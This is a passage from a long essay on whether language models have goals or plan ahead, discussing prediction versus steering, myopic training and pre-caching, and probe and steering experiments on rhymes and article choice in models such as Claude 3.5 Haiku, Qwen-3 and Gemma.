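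*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier forum post with many of the same ideas, gives an example. A model comes up with a very good explanation of a formula, people learn it, and it spreads into papers and blogs. The next model trains on those papers, and training strengthens whatever computation produces the explanation. The post warns that describing this as the model "wanting something" seems confusing, because nothing in the process requires the model to have intentions.

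Filan pointed to a much faster loop, in which the model reads each token it samples as part of the text. Kulveit agreed that this closes the loop while the model is running, although it doesn't change the model's weights.

### When a forecast comes true because someone made it

Sampling can make a model's prediction come true. If a model gives some probability to quoting an expert who doesn't exist, and the software happens to draw his name, the model has to continue from text that includes him. Kulveit and colleagues note that the model's own output becomes part of its input in the same way as anything else. They compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people mistake their own actions for someone else's.

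*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) goes further and describes language models as seeking to minimise prediction error, with their tokens as the actions that change their later input. The comparison with the arm is weak here. In the spinal cord, the difference between prediction and sensation drives the muscle until the difference is gone. When a language model writes, the software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, and no similar mechanism corrects the text if that token was unlikely.

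Nor does sampling push the text towards an ending on average. For any ending E, the rules of probability give

P(E) = Σ P(w) × P(E | w), summed over every possible next token w

Suppose the opening of a story gives the butler a 60 per cent chance of being guilty, and the next sentence is equally likely to mention his debts or his kindness. Mentioning his debts would raise the chance to 80 per cent and mentioning his kindness would lower it to 40, so the average is still 60. Each sampled sentence changes the chance of guilt in that story, but if the software samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities, about 60 stories in a hundred will end with a guilty butler. Lowering the temperature can change this figure by favouring likely tokens, but that is an effect of a sampling setting, not a desire.

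For comparison, a restaurant might hire a statistician to forecast its menus without telling her that the kitchen treats each forecast as an order. She forecasts fish for Friday because the restaurant has usually served it on Fridays, and the kitchen serves fish. Her forecast causes the meal, but she has no goal of getting anyone to eat fish. If she found out, she could no longer use accuracy to decide what to forecast, since a forecast of any dish the kitchen can make would come true. Her choice would then depend on something else, such as habit or her own taste.

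The head chef might also forecast fish and be right, because he has decided to serve it. So a forecast coming true does not tell us whether it expressed a goal. We learn more when something goes wrong. If a waiter brings out beef by mistake, the statistician changes her forecast for the wine from white to red, while the chef sends the beef back.

### Describing people as predictors

One argument from an online forum is that people's goal-directed acts can also be described as predictions. Jim, a commuter, turns on his turn signal. One explanation is that he wants to change lanes so that he can take the next exit, get to work and earn money. Another is that because he has a job, he is expected to go to work, and therefore to take this exit, and therefore to signal. The second explanation better accounts for Jim's mistake on Saturday, when he sets off to see his friend Bob and absent-mindedly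 takes the exit for work.

This is a good reply to the claim that a language model can't have goals because it is "just predicting the next token". If both descriptions can be true of Jim, both can be true of a model. But it doesn't follow that every prediction is a goal. When Jim notices where he is, he turns round and drives to Bob's house. Habit explains why he took the wrong exit, but he turns round because his goal is to see Bob. We could call the U-turn expected behaviour too, but we would have to know where he was trying to go in order to expect it.

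### Inserting an unexpected token

A researcher can test whether a language model returns to a predicted ending after the text departs from it. If the hidden state on the first page of a story encodes the butler's guilt, the researcher can insert a sentence halfway through about a bloody glove in the gardener's shed. The insertion doesn't change the earlier hidden states, so the researcher checks whether the later ones still encode the butler's guilt, and what the model writes next.

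| What the state is | What the model writes after the glove | What the later vectors encode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary prediction | More evidence against the gardener | The gardener's guilt |
| A stubborn prediction | More evidence against the butler, as if nobody had found the glove | The butler's guilt, with little trace of the glove |
| A preference separate from belief | The butler planted the glove | The glove in the shed and the butler's guilt |

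The prediction that persists despite contrary evidence resembles the example of the raised arm, in which the brain must give less weight to evidence that the arm is still down. A transformer could do something similar by giving the inserted sentence little weight in attention. The separate preference resembles that of the agent that still prefers red after learning that everything is blue.

An ordinary prediction could also produce the planted glove. Detective stories are full of false clues, so a model that forecasts them well might predict that the butler put it there. The researcher would need to know how much the glove should change the forecast. Suppose the butler is guilty in 60 per cent of human-written stories with this opening, in 45 per cent of those where the glove turns up in the shed, and in 10 per cent of those where the gardener then confesses. A model whose endings follow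 these figures is behaving like the statistician. If the butler is still guilty in 55 per cent of the model's stories after the confession, something is keeping the story to that ending. Nobody has a large enough collection of such stories, but a base model's endings could give a rough estimate to compare with a post-trained model's endings.

The result is harder to interpret if the user specified the ending. When a user asks for a story in which the butler is guilty, a good predictor of texts that follow such requests will also keep him guilty, whatever evidence the police find in the story. The model may keep the ending because it is predicting what an author committed to that ending would write.

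Active inference suggests that base models should mostly update their beliefs. Kulveit agreed with Filan that prediction training has no real equivalent of fixed priors, though he thinks that later training tries to fix some of a model's beliefs, such as what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these fixed beliefs go very deep, since people had removed the safety training from very large models for less than a hundred dollars. Kulveit accepted that humans differ from models here, because their fixed priors are present from the start and shape everything they learn. Still, the low cost of removing a state by retraining is poor evidence of how that state behaves before it is removed. Hunger, for example, is easily removed by a meal, but until then it can lead a person to work around obstacles to get food.

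## What training on prediction loss rewards

Animals feel hunger because, over many generations, those that looked for food left more offspring than those that didn't. Training a base model on prediction also selects for what works, but only in the sense of lowering the loss on text already written. This training might give the model the goal of low loss, some other goal that helps with prediction, or no goal at all.

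### The process and its product

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped the model with what the model computes. Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring people who survived and reproduced. But someone doing arithmetic just remembers to carry the one, without thinking about sex or reasoning that a right answer will lead to good grades, a good job and eventually children. Prediction training could likewise produce a model that does arithmetic without any internal step that resembles working out which token comes next.

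The essay's example is a study of how Claude predicts line breaks. To predict whether a line is about to end, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents such counts as positions on coiled curves in six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. Yet one can describe the whole mechanism in terms of character counts and line widths, without mentioning loss.

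On the representationalist view, low loss is the model's goal only if some part of the hidden state represents low loss and causes the model to write text that achieves it. A model with this goal would tend to write predictable text, and might repeat one word forever if nobody interrupted it. Base models do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, but a simpler explanation is that in human text, a phrase that has already occurred five times in a row will probably occur a sixth time.

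### Where the parallel with evolution fails

The essay calls its own comparison "slightly off". Evolution corresponds most closely to the AI company, which chooses a learning method but doesn't specify what the model learns, and prediction training corresponds to learning within one person's life. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain adjusts its connections to predict the next sensation, so a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". This version makes the same point about arithmetic, but only for readers who accept the theory.

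The essay doesn't discuss another difference between evolution and training, which matters more for goals. Evolution acts on the consequences of what animals do. A fox that catches a hen has more food for her cubs, so her actions affect how many of them survive. A base model's predictions don't affect the text it is trained on. Evolution therefore explains why foxes have goals better than training on prediction loss would explain why a base model has them.

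Training is also more direct than evolution. The human genome is far too small to specify everything a person needs to know, whereas training adjusts every weight of a language model according to its effect on the loss. So a base model may match its objective more closely than people match theirs, at least on text that resembles its training data. The match may be worse in unfamiliar conditions, such as when the model reads its own writing. The essay mentions a human example of such a mismatch, a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction.

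The parallel is still a good reason not to infer a model's goal from its training objective, an inference Millière and Buckner also warn against. But the parallel is not evidence that the model has a different goal.

Others expect prediction training to produce goals eventually. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons. A system that predicts a complicated world would probably need internal parts that steer its attention towards what is relevant. And the best way to predict something is often to steer the world until the prediction comes true, as a scientist does when designing and running an experiment. The first reason is plausible, but a part that directs attention inside the network steers the network's computation, not the text. The second reason holds for a scientist but not for a base model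 in training, which can't choose what to do next.

### Why the training text does not reward steering

A language model would be steering if it favoured a token because of what that token leads to. Suppose that in the training text, token A comes first 60 per cent of the time and is followed by one of four equally likely tokens, while token B comes first 40 per cent of the time and is always followed by the same token. If low loss rewarded steering, a model should favour B, because the token after B is easy to predict.

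Assume that the model has learned what follows each token. Its average loss over the two positions is then

loss = −0.6 ln P(A) − 0.4 ln P(B) + 0.6 ln 4

The last term is the loss from guessing among the four tokens that follow A. A model that matches the training text, giving A 60 per cent and B 40 per cent, has a loss of 0.673 on the first token and 0.832 on the second, or about 1.50 in total. (The unit is the nat, which natural logarithms give.) If the model puts 90 per cent on B, its loss on the first token rises to 1.424. Its loss on the second token is still 0.832, because the training text continues with A as often as before. Favouring B, which has the easier continuation, therefore raises the total loss to about 2.26.

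*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of training "consequence-blind", because a model's best prediction doesn't depend on what effects the prediction has. The post describes this as one of the most common sources of confusion about language models. People hear that training minimises loss over a whole text and conclude that the model learns to make the rest of the text easier to predict.

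The result changes if we score the model on text it generates. Suppose the software draws the first token from the model's probabilities, and the second token follows the same pattern as before. The average loss on the second token now depends on the probability the model gave A.

| Probability the model gives to B | Average loss on the training text | Average loss on the model's own text |
| --- | --- | --- |
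| 40% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 2.26 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 3.60 | 0.07 |

The model minimizes loss on its own text by always writing B. If it also controls the second token, it could do equally well by always writing A followed by the same one of the four tokens, because any text it is certain to write has zero loss. B is better only when something else writes what follows, such as a user whose replies to A are hard to predict.

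Training on such text doesn't necessarily push a model towards B, however. An ordinary training step treats the text as given, whoever wrote it. When the software has drawn A, the step makes A more likely, and when it has drawn B, the step makes B more likely. On average, the two pushes cancel out exactly, where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction and size of the change that a step would make to the weights:

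P(A) × ∇ln P(A) + P(B) × ∇ln P(B) = ∇P(A) + ∇P(B) = 0

The sum is zero because the two probabilities always add up to one. A training method rewards steering only if it credits the choice of B for the low loss that follows. Reinforcement learning can do this with any score. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that OpenAI's o1 is no longer consequence-blind, because the company used reinforcement learning to train it on the model's own written reasoning.

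The post also raises a concern about models that learn from text written by other models, or by earlier versions of themselves. Such text doesn't change during a training run, so the calculation for the training text still applies. But if a model's data were whatever it was about to predict, accuracy would no longer determine what it should predict. The restaurant's statistician would be in the same position if she found out about the kitchen.

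Prediction training penalises steering wherever it shows up in predictions of the training text. But a model could have a tendency to steer that appears only when its input is text it generated. Prediction training would neither reward nor remove this tendency, because the loss doesn't measure the model's behaviour on its own text.

### Thinking ahead without steering

A model can lower its loss by working out what is likely to come later in a text, even though it can't change that text. For example, considering how the opponent would reply helps it predict the next move in a chess game between strong players. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, another LessWrong post, compares a language model to a spy who wants to drive like a local. She first notices that U-turns are rare, and then that few cars enter dead ends. Eventually she realises that most drivers are going somewhere, and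 that she needs a map and an idea of likely destinations to make convincing turns.

People who write detective stories usually know who did it before they plant the clues. A model that can tell from the first page that the butler is probably guilty will predict later clues better. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes this kind of prediction as an average over what the text as a whole might be:

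P(next words) = Σ P(next words | plan) × P(plan), summed over every possible plan

Suppose the butler is guilty in 60 per cent of stories with this opening, the gardener is guilty in the rest, and each clue points to the guilty man 80 per cent of the time. The first clue then points to the butler with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 per cent. A model that assigns this probability has an average loss of 0.69 on the clue. A model that already treats the butler's guilt as certain assigns a probability of 80 per cent instead, and its average loss is 0.83.

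Prediction loss therefore rewards inferring the plan an author may have, and penalises committing to a plan too early. The spy could pick a distant city at random and drive there, but a language model can't do the equivalent within a single forward pass, because the random draw comes after the pass. Training should lead a base model, at least, to keep several endings open, which is relevant to Williams's observation that Claude keeps several rhymes active at once.

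The difference between an estimate and a commitment shrinks as the story goes on. After five clues, four of which point to the butler, a reasonable estimate of his guilt is 99 per cent. If the model is writing the story, those clues may have come from a few random draws early on. From then on, the model will write much like an author who had decided from the start that the butler did it.

### Why training can reward preparation

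If a model infers the butler's guilt on the first page, storing the result in the hidden state for later positions to use would be more efficient than inferring it again at every later token. But the loss at each position measures only the prediction of the next token, so it isn't obvious why training would reward storing the result.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explained this by splitting up the gradient. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but we can pretend that each position i has its own copy, θᵢ. If Lⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss is

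∇L = Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ

where the first sum covers every position and the second covers every pair in which j comes after i. The terms in the first sum improve the computation at each position for that position's own prediction. Those in the second sum exist because of attention. For example, ∂L₆₀/∂θ₂₀ measures how a small change to the computation at position 20 would affect the loss at position 60. A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms of the first type and 2,016 of the second. But there is strength as well as number. In Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, Wu and colleagues found that the combined gradient for later predictions was consistently smaller than the gradient for each position's own.

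A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, to show why the preparation has to happen in the hidden state. Suppose a model has to predict the tenth number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89, but the part that makes the second prediction is too small to calculate 89 from scratch. Training wouldn't teach the model to write 55.0000000000034 first, storing the ninth number, 34, in the decimals so that it could later add the two. The extra digits would make the first prediction worse, and the training software would replace them with a plain 55 before the second prediction anyway. Later positions do receive the hidden state exactly as the model computed it.

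Information about later text can get into a hidden state in two ways, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something to predict the next token, and it also turns out to be useful at later positions. For example, if the second sentence of a story describes the butler's nervous hands, a representation of his guilt may already help predict that sentence. If the same representation also helps predict the text on page ten, that would be an example of breadcrumbs.

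Training on a murder mystery rewards a stored representation of the butler's guilt because it helps predict clues that a human author has already written. Neither storing that representation nor predicting those clues amounts to steering the story. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same representation influences the clues when the model writes a story.

### Measuring preparation by removing it

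Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by training models without the second sum, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states through attention, but the loss at later positions doesn't affect how it computes them, so any useful information it finds there is a breadcrumb. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

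They first tried this on an artificial task that should require pre-caching. A small two-layer transformer receives a series of random numbers, each with an on/off switch. The right answer is the current number x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. The easiest method is to calculate each sine when its number arrives and add up ten stored results later, but the sine doesn't help with the answer at its own position. A model that waits has to calculate ten sines at once in a single layer.

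| How often the switch is on | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. In the ordinary models, probes of the hidden state at each number's position found that number's sine. This happened even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time and about 90 per cent of the sines never contributed to any answer.

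This shows that a transformer can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. Wu and colleagues tested whether predicting ordinary language requires it by training versions of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss | What it can read from earlier positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.28 | Hidden states shaped by present and later loss |
| Myopic | 3.40 | Hidden states shaped only by the loss at their own position |
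| Locally myopic | 3.26 | The hidden states of the finished ordinary model |
| Bigram | 5.33 | Nothing |

The myopia gap is 0.12, which means that the ordinary model typically gives the right token about 13 per cent more probability than the myopic model does. Reading earlier positions at all lowers the loss by 2.05, from 5.33 to 3.28, and the myopic model achieves 94 per cent of that improvement. Preparing for later tokens worsens the prediction of the next one only slightly. The locally myopic model can devote each forward pass entirely to the next token, because another model has already prepared the earlier hidden states, but its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

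They then trained eight Pythia models further, using either the ordinary or the myopic method. The models had between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, and from 70 million upwards, the gap grew with model size. Researchers at the company Conjecture had seen the same trend in informal experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, according to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, but they published no figures. The Pythia experiments may underestimate the gap, because all eight models started with whatever pre-caching they had learned in earlier ordinary training.

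These early results come from models that are tiny by 2026 standards. The short passages are at least as serious a limit. Sixty-four tokens is about three sentences, so the experiments can't show how a model carries information about a murderer's identity through a whole story.

Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to five digits, written backwards and padded with zeros. When they padded the numbers to ten digits, the ordinary model got 99 per cent of the hardest problems right, more than with less padding. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39 per cent to 5 per cent with the extra padding. The ordinary model had apparently learned to use the positions of the easily predicted zeros for calculation, something myopic training does not reward.

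### Later work on pre-caching

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a third way for a hidden state to acquire information that the next token doesn't need, which they call circuit sharing. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a computation that is useful at one position will also happen at positions where it isn't. In a model that had learned Othello from lists of moves, they examined squares whose colour made no difference to the next legal move. The model represented these squares less well than the ones that mattered, but still better than chance. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to these representations. So a representation that is useless for the next token isn't necessarily a preparation for later ones.

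Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a much larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues had. The average loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without. The gap may be larger partly because the methods differ. Wu and colleagues let the weights that produce keys and values learn from the position that reads them. Rofin and colleagues describe a version that blocks this too, which makes it harder for a model to use even breadcrumbs. The myopic models represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, but pre-caching seemed to matter more for representing how far through the story a passage was.

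For a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues couldn't repeat the training, so they removed one feature at a time from the finished model's hidden state. For each of 14,565 features, they compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on the predictions after it:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

A high Q suggests pre-caching. Features with a very high or very low Q were more often about computer code or the formal structure of a text. Rofin and colleagues then trained a simple linear map to use the hidden state to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The map relied more on features with a low Q, which mattered most for the next token. They consider this strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs. It is good evidence for short distances, but they measured Q over only about ten tokens, so a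 feature that mattered a page later would not have stood out.

If one vector has to serve both the next prediction and later ones, the two uses might compete. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the model an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position and keeps the vectors at the original position for later use. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million weights and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

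Much of that improvement came from the extra computation. Monea and colleagues also trained models that had the extra position but used it for both purposes. Separating the two uses lowered the loss by about a further 0.02, almost the same amount at every model size. So the two uses compete only slightly, and there is no sign in these experiments that they compete more as models grow. This is compatible with the growing gap in the Pythia models, since a larger model could do more pre-caching and also have more room for it.

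### Tasks where prediction training fails to teach planning

The gradient terms for later tokens let a model learn to prepare for them, but don't guarantee that it will. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) with a simple planning task that both a transformer and Mamba, a rival architecture, failed to learn. They blame teacher forcing, which gives the model the true preceding text at every step.

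A maze shows how this can happen. Five unbranching corridors lead from the entrance, and one ends at the exit. A model trains on correct routes. When it predicts the second step, it has already read the correct first step, so it only needs to follow the corridor. This rule gets every step right except the first, where the model guesses and is right one time in five. It could do better by working backwards from the exit, but it already predicts the later steps correctly, so they no longer train it to do that.

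How far ahead a model looks thus depends on what it has trained on. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained on an artificial grammar prepared for only the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also prepared for the end of the path. In a machine learning conference talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan described small tasks requiring far-sighted planning, on which models failed when trained to predict one token at a time and succeeded when trained to predict several. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues think that predicting several tokens still captures mostly short-range connections, and propose training models to predict a summary of the upcoming text. This would directly reward long-horizon prediction, but it still wouldn't reward steering, because the summary describes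 text that somebody has already written.

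## Experiments on whether hidden states steer later text

Prediction training can reward a model for storing information about later text, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it writes. Researchers have tested this mainly with single words, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. They use probes to find out what information a hidden state contains, and interventions to test how it affects later text.

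### What a probe can show

Researchers can train a probe to read a word from a hidden state several tokens before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why a successful probe doesn't show that the model has a plan. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably read many of the later numbers from the hidden state at "4", because that number determines the rest. But the model only has to add two each time. A hidden state may also contain information that the model never uses.

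Most early work relied on decoding alone. As Hanna and Ameisen recount, Pal and colleagues decoded later tokens from hidden states in 2023 without calling this planning. In 2025, Pochinkov decoded the topic of a paragraph that a model was about to write, and Dong and colleagues predicted attributes of a story from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Both interpreted their results as evidence of planning.

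Hanna and Ameisen tested this inference. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They used a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would choose. For Llama 3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the hidden state at that token, in every layer, with the one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model relied on the information the probe found, it should have written the other animal. Every model did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and most of the time the animal didn't change.

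The model could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so when it had to name the animal, it could work out a suitable one from the story. The information at the last token predicted the animal fairly well, but the model mostly didn't need it. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but a mouse or a squirrel could also have been small and curious.

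Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used simple probes to predict later tokens in general text from the hidden states of three large open models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The same kind of probe did much better in rhyming couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. This is one reason so much of the research is about verse.

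Because probes leave many questions unanswered, Hanna and Ameisen require two causal effects before they say a model plans. The representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas" might cause "Austin" to appear two tokens later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so this would only be forward planning.

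### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the later work responds to an experiment Anthropic researchers published in 2025, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised this by writing a plausible line and choosing a rhyming word only at the end.

The researchers used a transcoder, a second network trained to express part of a model's computation as many features. Ideally, each feature is active for only one kind of content, such as the word "rabbit". The representations of "rabbit" and "habit" that Williams discusses are features that were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The comparison with something starving also disappeared, which is the effect on earlier words that Williams mentions.

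The researchers also tried to make the model end its line with a word of their choice. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one position after another. This intervention had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, the "green" feature led to "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". In another poem, the "rabbit" feature produced a line that ended "like a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents something about the animal as well as the word.

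This is the best evidence so far that a hidden state can work like the shopper's list in Anscombe's story. "Green" did not rhyme in most of these poems, yet the model still built a sensible line that led up to it. But adding a feature shows how the model uses such a state when researchers put it there. Suppressing "rabbit" reveals more about the model's ordinary behaviour, because the model had formed that state itself.

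It is less clear how often the model forms a plan. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may often write without a plan. Jacopin adds that they did not report how strongly they had to push the features, and that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the result from start to finish, because the model and the transcoder are proprietary.

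### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose "an" only if it already has some information about the noun. Of the 458 prompts, 105 needed "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common article. The largest got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time.

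In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promoted "an". Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", raising the features for the noun to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely. Doing the same to randomly chosen features had little effect. These interventions also had little effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

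Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features for "accountant" promote "an" merely because the two words' vectors happen to point in similar directions. They changed the noun's features while holding all the others fixed, so that only the direct effect on the output remained. Most of the effect disappeared, so the noun's features had been working largely through other features. The model may instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that kind of explanation is less plausible for their second task, in which a model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Models with fewer than 8 billion weights often wrote "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the answer in time to choose the verb.

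*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, counting base and post-trained versions separately. The researchers asked questions that suggested an answer such as "an eye" and added a vector near the end of the question that pushed the model towards "a heart". All 23 models then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. However, the researchers calculated the vector by comparing questions about eyes with questions about hearts, and answers to the eye questions nearly always begin with "an". The vector may therefore have contained the article as well as the noun, in which case the change of noun need not have caused the change of article.

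They also ran a small experiment on Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights. When they asked how many keys were left after someone had lost 4 out of 7, steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of runs and "1" in 58 per cent. Just adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1", so steering did more than change the verb. But this was an unusually clear case, and on most questions steering rarely changed the number.

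### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues also studied couplets with a much simpler method than a transcoder. To steer a model from rhymes in "-ick" to rhymes in "-ain", they collected 85 first lines of each kind and averaged the hidden states at the end of the line:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for lines in "-ain" − average for lines in "-ick")

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but with steering it tended to write "enduring sun and rain" instead.

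To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines on their own, deleted the last word and asked the model to fill it in. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model cannot see that the missing word should rhyme with "brick". If it still writes "trick" or another rhyme more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must have set up the rhyme. Every model produced rhymes more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

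Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result for the Qwen-3 models. By weakening the features for one rhyme sound and strengthening those for another, they got the larger models to switch rhymes in about 40 per cent of couplets. They then removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, and had the models complete each one while still steered. The models produced the new rhyme about as often in both cases, so the earlier words written under steering had not made the new rhyme any easier.

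The two tests probably differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which strongly pushed the model toward the new rhyme whatever came before it, so a small advantage from better preparation would be hard to see. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the preparation could help. Their result shows that some preparation takes place, but not that there is much of it.

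The features also suggested that most of the computation behind a rhyme happens late in the line. Near the end of the second line, Qwen-3 features that mark the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picked up the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened those features at the start of the line, the rhyme came more than two words early. In a few couplets, they found that a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was already active while the model wrote "in the". They used features of this kind to steer continuations of children's stories. Even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of the results were coherent and contained both the word and a phrase that prepared for it.

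### Whether relying on an earlier word is a plan

Ma and Rui tested where in the prompt the information about the rhyme is held when the model uses it. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, for example "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that" and the same text with "fear" in place of "fright". They then used patching, which copies the hidden state at one position from the second prompt into the first. If the model then continues with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", the copied state contained the information about the rhyme.

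They did this at the rhyme word and at the line break after it, in 14 models from three families. The table shows the results for four of the larger models when the researchers replaced the state in all layers at once. In all four, a probe could predict the coming rhyme better from the state at the line break than from the state at the first word of the next line.

| Model | Lines that switched rhyme after patching the rhyme word | Lines that switched rhyme after patching the line break |
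| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

All four models had readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. This may be because attention at the line break routinely collects information about the preceding word, whether or not later computation uses it.

When the researchers patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, only the state at the rhyme word mattered in the early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, the rhyme word's influence dropped and the state at the line break became the main influence. Replacing the line-break state in the most effective layer redirected 63 per cent of the lines. This figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates between 40 and 90 per cent, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 48 to 78 per cent. They traced most of the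 effect to five attention heads, the parts of a layer that make separate comparisons in parallel. Those five alone redirected 57 per cent of the lines.

Ma and Rui largely agree with Maar and colleagues about where steering works, although their result seems to contradict Maar and colleagues' claim that implicit planning is a universal mechanism that starts at 1 billion weights. Maar and colleagues chose the most effective position for each model, and steering at the last word of the first line worked for all of them. Steering at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test the latter. The two teams still disagree about whether a model that relies on the earlier rhyme word is planning. Maar and colleagues count this as a plan if it also affects the words in between. Ma and Rui look for a plan at the line break and say that the models without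 one just condition on the rhyme word throughout.

Ma and Rui have the better case on forward planning. Changing the hidden state at "fright" to resemble the one at "fear" is much like editing the prompt, and an edited prompt would change the rhyme in any model that can rhyme, including one that improvises. Successful steering at that word is therefore weak evidence of a plan.

The test with the deleted last word is better evidence, because improvising a rhyme at the end would not make the earlier words lead up to it. But a record of the previous line, rather than a rhyme already chosen, may influence those words. A poet who has not yet chosen a rhyme can look back at "fright" before writing each word and avoid anything that would make rhyming difficult. This poet could reasonably be said to have the goal of rhyming, but not of ending with "night".

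Maar and colleagues steered two models at the line break to try to make them end a line with "light" rather than "night", or the reverse. This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between different rhyme sounds could. So the hidden state at the line break seems to determine the sound more firmly than the word in these models. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are more specific, perhaps because it is a more capable model.

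### Models that improvise

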